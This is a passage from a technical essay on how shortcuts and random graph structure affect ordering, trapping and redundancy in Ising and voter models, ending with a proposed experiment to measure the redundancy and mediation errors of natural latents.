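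Shortcuts also change how easily an observer can identify the phase just above the threshold. Herrero finds that with shortcuts, the magnetization grows as the square root of the distance from the transition, whereas on the plain grid it grows as the eighth root, which rises much more steeply at first. According to the exact formulas for large networks, when β is 1% above each network's own threshold, a single spin matches the majority 84% of the time on the grid but only 62% on a random graph with four neighbours per node. Just above the threshold, an observer therefore needs a larger region on the random graph to identify the phase.

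### The voter model on a ring with shortcuts

These results describe equilibrium. In simulations that start from random values, shortcuts can keep a network disordered for a long time.

In *Incomplete ordering of the voter model on small-world networks*, Castellano, Vilone and Vespignani ran the voter model 1,000 times on rings of 200 to 3,200 nodes with k = 2 and p = 0.05. On a plain ring, the share of links between disagreeing nodes falls steadily, and consensus takes time proportional to N². With shortcuts, this share soon levels off until a chance fluctuation produces consensus, after a time proportional to N. The network with shortcuts has more disagreement than the plain ring for most of the run, yet it reaches consensus sooner.

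In networks of 100,000 nodes, with p between 0.0002 and 0.005, the plateau began after a time proportional to 1/p² and its height was proportional to p. Patches of agreement therefore grow to a length of order 1/p and then stop. A region of adjacent nodes can still be used to estimate the network's current overall share, but it has to contain many patches, which at p = 0.001 means many thousands of nodes. As in the earlier comparison of grids and random graphs, smaller patches make a region of a given size a better sample of that share.

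### Trapping at zero temperature

The Ising model can get stuck permanently at zero temperature, the limit of infinite β. Each redrawn spin takes the value of most of its neighbours, or is set by a coin flip if they are tied, so the number of edges joining opposite spins never rises.

Even a plain square grid does not always reach full agreement. Spirin, Krapivsky and Redner found in *Freezing in Ising Ferromagnets* that, from a random start, it does so about two thirds of the time and freezes into stripes about one third of the time.

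Boyer and Miramontes, in *Interface Motion and Pinning in Small World Networks*, explain how shortcuts make this worse. On a ring where each node has two neighbours, a spin at the boundary between a +1 patch and a −1 patch has one neighbour of each sign. The boundary therefore wanders at random until it meets another boundary and both disappear. If a node at the boundary also has a shortcut, the spin at the shortcut's other end breaks the tie. The boundary can pass the node in the direction that makes the two ends agree, but can't come back. Boundaries soon get trapped between nodes whose shortcuts pull in opposite directions, and the patches stop growing.

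In their simulations of rings with 100,000 nodes, patches stopped growing at a size proportional to 1/p. On grids of 1,500 × 1,500, the final patch size was proportional to p^(−2/3). At p = 0.01, a region of ten adjacent nodes on such a ring usually lies within one patch. Observing the region then reveals that patch's value almost perfectly but gives very little information about which value is most common overall.

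In *Zero-temperature Glauber dynamics on small-world networks*, Herrero (2009) simulated networks of up to 400 × 400 nodes, ranging from a grid to a random network with an average of four neighbours per node. With 6,400 nodes and p = 0.1, fewer than 1% of runs reached full agreement, far below the grid's two thirds. Larger values of p raised this fraction, but for every p from 0.1 to 1 it fell exponentially as the network grew. In runs with 90,000 nodes and p = 0.1 that failed to order, the average size of the magnetization was 0.057, so a single spin leaves more than 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

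A slight initial majority changes the outcome. When Herrero started 52% of the spins at +1, larger networks ended closer to full agreement, as one would expect from the phase-ordering theorems for biased starts.

Trapped states on random graphs differ from the patches on a ring. In *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks*, Castellano, Loreto and colleagues tested whether these states were caused by small, tightly connected communities that stay in a different state from the rest of the network. If they were, the magnetization would stay far from zero. But it was close to zero, and the network had split into two domains of roughly equal size with a great many edges between them. The same graph reached full agreement in some runs and split in others. The many edges between the domains therefore did not force them to agree, contrary to the fourth step of the argument for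 easier redundancy.

Häggström (2002), in *Zero-temperature dynamics for the ferromagnetic Ising model on random graphs*, proved that for any fixed average number of neighbours, the dynamics fail to reach the minimum number of disagreeing edges as the number of nodes grows. The simulations that prompted the proof, in *Freezing in random graph ferromagnets*, used graphs of 10,000 nodes.

The theorem allows almost complete consensus, because tiny structures are enough to prevent perfect agreement. Suppose two linked nodes each have two further neighbours, and the group has no other links. Its two halves can settle on opposite values, since each central node has two neighbours on its own side and one on the other. A large random graph of this type contains many such isolated groups. Castellano and colleagues quote a lower bound from Häggström's work on the share of disagreeing edges, and it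 is only about 10⁻²⁰ for an average of seven neighbours. The evidence that the majority itself disappears comes from the simulations.

These simulations also test the assumption that a node's neighbours are a fair sample of the whole network. If it held and every node had seven neighbours, an initial magnetization of 0.001 would grow to order one in about six units of time. In *Zero temperature Glauber dynamics on complex networks*, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras show that for networks whose nodes have very unequal numbers of neighbours, the assumption predicts full agreement within a time of order log N at most. Many of their simulation runs never reached it. The assumption fails once domains form, because a node's neighbours then mostly belong to the same domain as the node itself.

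Trapping becomes rarer when nodes have enough neighbours. Castellano and colleagues find that the complete graph always orders. Das and Sen (2005) find in *Zero temperature dynamics of Ising model on a densely connected small world* that a densely connected small-world network reaches full agreement within a few steps. *Order-disorder transition in the zero-temperature Ising model on random graphs* (2022) places the transition between order and disorder at an average number of neighbours that grows slowly with the size of the graph. A large enough network with a fixed number of neighbours per node therefore falls on the disordered side of the transition.

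### Why a network can favour order and fail to reach it

At equilibrium, a configuration's probability depends only on its number of disagreeing edges, but the intermediate steps determine whether the process reaches a probable configuration.

In Herrero's fully rewired networks, about 17% of edges joined disagreeing nodes in the runs that failed to order, or about 54,400 of the 320,000 edges in a network of 160,000 nodes. At β = 2, the counting argument used earlier for even splits shows that all configurations with at least this much disagreement have a combined probability below e^(−106,000), so they almost never occur at equilibrium. At zero temperature, the failed runs still couldn't reach full agreement, because every route there included a step that would increase the number of disagreeing edges.

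Zero-temperature runs are therefore poor evidence about equilibrium, as *Absorbing states of zero-temperature Glauber dynamics in random networks* (2011) warns. They also don't show how long a network stays trapped at a positive temperature. On Boyer and Miramontes's ring, a boundary can pass a shortcut in the unfavourable direction if one spin takes the value that two of its three neighbours oppose. This becomes rarer as β rises, and at β = 5 it happens once in 22,000 redraws.

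Boyer and Miramontes use these jumps to estimate where the ring's ordered phase begins. Jumps allow patches to merge at a rate of about e^(−2β), while thermal noise creates new patches inside old ones at a rate of about e^(−4β)/p between neighbouring shortcuts. The ring orders when the first rate is higher, which happens above β ≈ ½ ln(1/p). For p = 0.03, this formula gives a threshold of 1.75, and their simulations gave about 1.5. The same shortcuts therefore stabilize a global majority at low positive temperatures but prevent one from forming at zero temperature.

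Gheissari and colleagues note that physicists generally expect the magnetization to drift away from zero at positive temperatures until one phase dominates. It may be much harder to escape the friendly bisections of a random graph, where many nodes can have several more neighbours on their own side than on the other.

### A test on networks of Gaussian variables

Wentworth tested numerically whether a small summary carries the information that distant parts of a network share. The test used a spatial network, a triangulation of about 50,000 random points in a plane. Each node's value was a weighted sum of its parents' values (the parents being some of its neighbors) plus independent Gaussian noise. The weights were random, with variance 2/3.

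Wentworth picked three neighbourhoods at random, two of which contained 109 and 129 nodes, and computed the covariance matrix between the first and each of the other two. In a Gaussian system, the rank of this matrix is the number of variables needed to summarize all the information one neighbourhood carries about the other. Allowing for rounding error, the rank was at most seven for one pair and eight for the other, and probably about three for both. The two most important directions in the first neighbourhood were nearly the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. When Wentworth enlarged a neighbourhood, the summary stayed the same size even though the border grew, so the summary was not just a list of the border variables.

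The same test on Erdős–Rényi random graphs, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, is the closest thing to a direct comparison between a spatial and a well-mixed network. It worked better than Wentworth had expected for neighbourhoods only a few steps apart, but the summaries needed 10 or 12 variables and matched only some of the time. This is weak evidence against the claim that good mixing makes natural latents easier to find, partly because Wentworth reports these runs only briefly and doesn't say whether the two networks had the same number of links per node.

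The test also differs from the redundancy error because a rank counts every correlated direction equally, however weak the correlation. If the best summaries of two neighbourhoods have a correlation of 0.1, they count as one shared variable but share only 0.007 bits of information. The match of 0.996 means that the same features of the first neighbourhood are relevant to the other two, but the other two may still give only a rough estimate of those features.

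The choice of weights also limits the comparison. Noise removes all long-range information when the weights are weak, and a single component dominates the whole system when they are strong. Wentworth deliberately chose weights at the boundary between these cases, so the test did not cover the case where one global variable dominates, which is where the argument for easier redundancy is most plausible.

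### The missing measurement

A brief search found no direct measurement of redundancy and mediation errors on an expander, although one may exist. A simple experiment would provide this measurement by running the same Ising model on a ring, a square grid with wrapped edges and a random regular graph, each with a million nodes and four neighbours per node. In the ring, each node would be linked to the two nearest nodes on either side.

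The experiment would take Λ to be the sign of the magnetization and estimate Wentworth and Lorell's two error terms, H(Λ|Xᵢ) for single regions and I(X₁;X₂|Λ) for pairs of regions. It would plot the first against region size, and the second against region size and the gap between regions.

One set of runs should use the same β on all three networks. A second set should adjust β until the grid and the random graph have the same magnetization, so that any remaining difference in redundancy comes from how minority spins cluster. Exact formulas already give some of the values for large networks.

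| | Ring | Square grid | Random 4-regular graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| β that gives a magnetization of 0.9 | None | 0.492 | 0.471 |
| Chance that a minority spin's neighbour is also in the minority, at that β | – | 30% | 22% |
| Nodes within 10 hops | 41 | 221 | Up to 118,097 |

Minority spins cluster less on the random graph than on the grid, so small regions should identify the phase somewhat better on the random graph, even at equal magnetization. According to the tree equations, at β = 0.5 observing a single node leaves 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the phase, and observing a node with its four neighbours leaves 0.018 bits. The grid has no similarly simple formula for the five-node region, but a simulation would supply the value.

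The last row of the table shows why the plots should show mediation error against the number of excluded nodes as well as the number of hops. A gap of ten hops on the random graph may remove nearly all the remaining dependence between two small regions, but it also excludes up to a tenth of the network around each node.

The mediation error will be hard to measure because it is small. With two regions of five spins, a simple estimate from a million independent samples is too high by about 0.0007 bits, even if the regions are independent. The true value at a gap of five hops on the random graph is probably below a millionth of a bit. Repeating the estimate after randomly re-pairing the two regions' samples within each phase would show how much of the result is bias.

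Standard Glauber runs would stay in one phase, so the equilibrium part needs a method that flips whole clusters of spins, like the one Barrat and Weigt used. A few graphs of each random type may be enough, since *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) cites numerical evidence that a single large small-world network behaves like the average over many. Testing intermediate networks would show whether the errors change gradually. The rewiring method in *Ising Model Scaling Behaviour on z-Preserving Small-World Networks* can produce these networks without changing any node's number of neighbours.

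A final set of runs should use Glauber dynamics at positive temperatures, starting from fair coin flips. Recording H(Λ|Xᵢ) over time would show how soon regions begin to reflect one majority, and whether the traps seen at zero temperature delay this longer on the random graph than stripes do on the grid.
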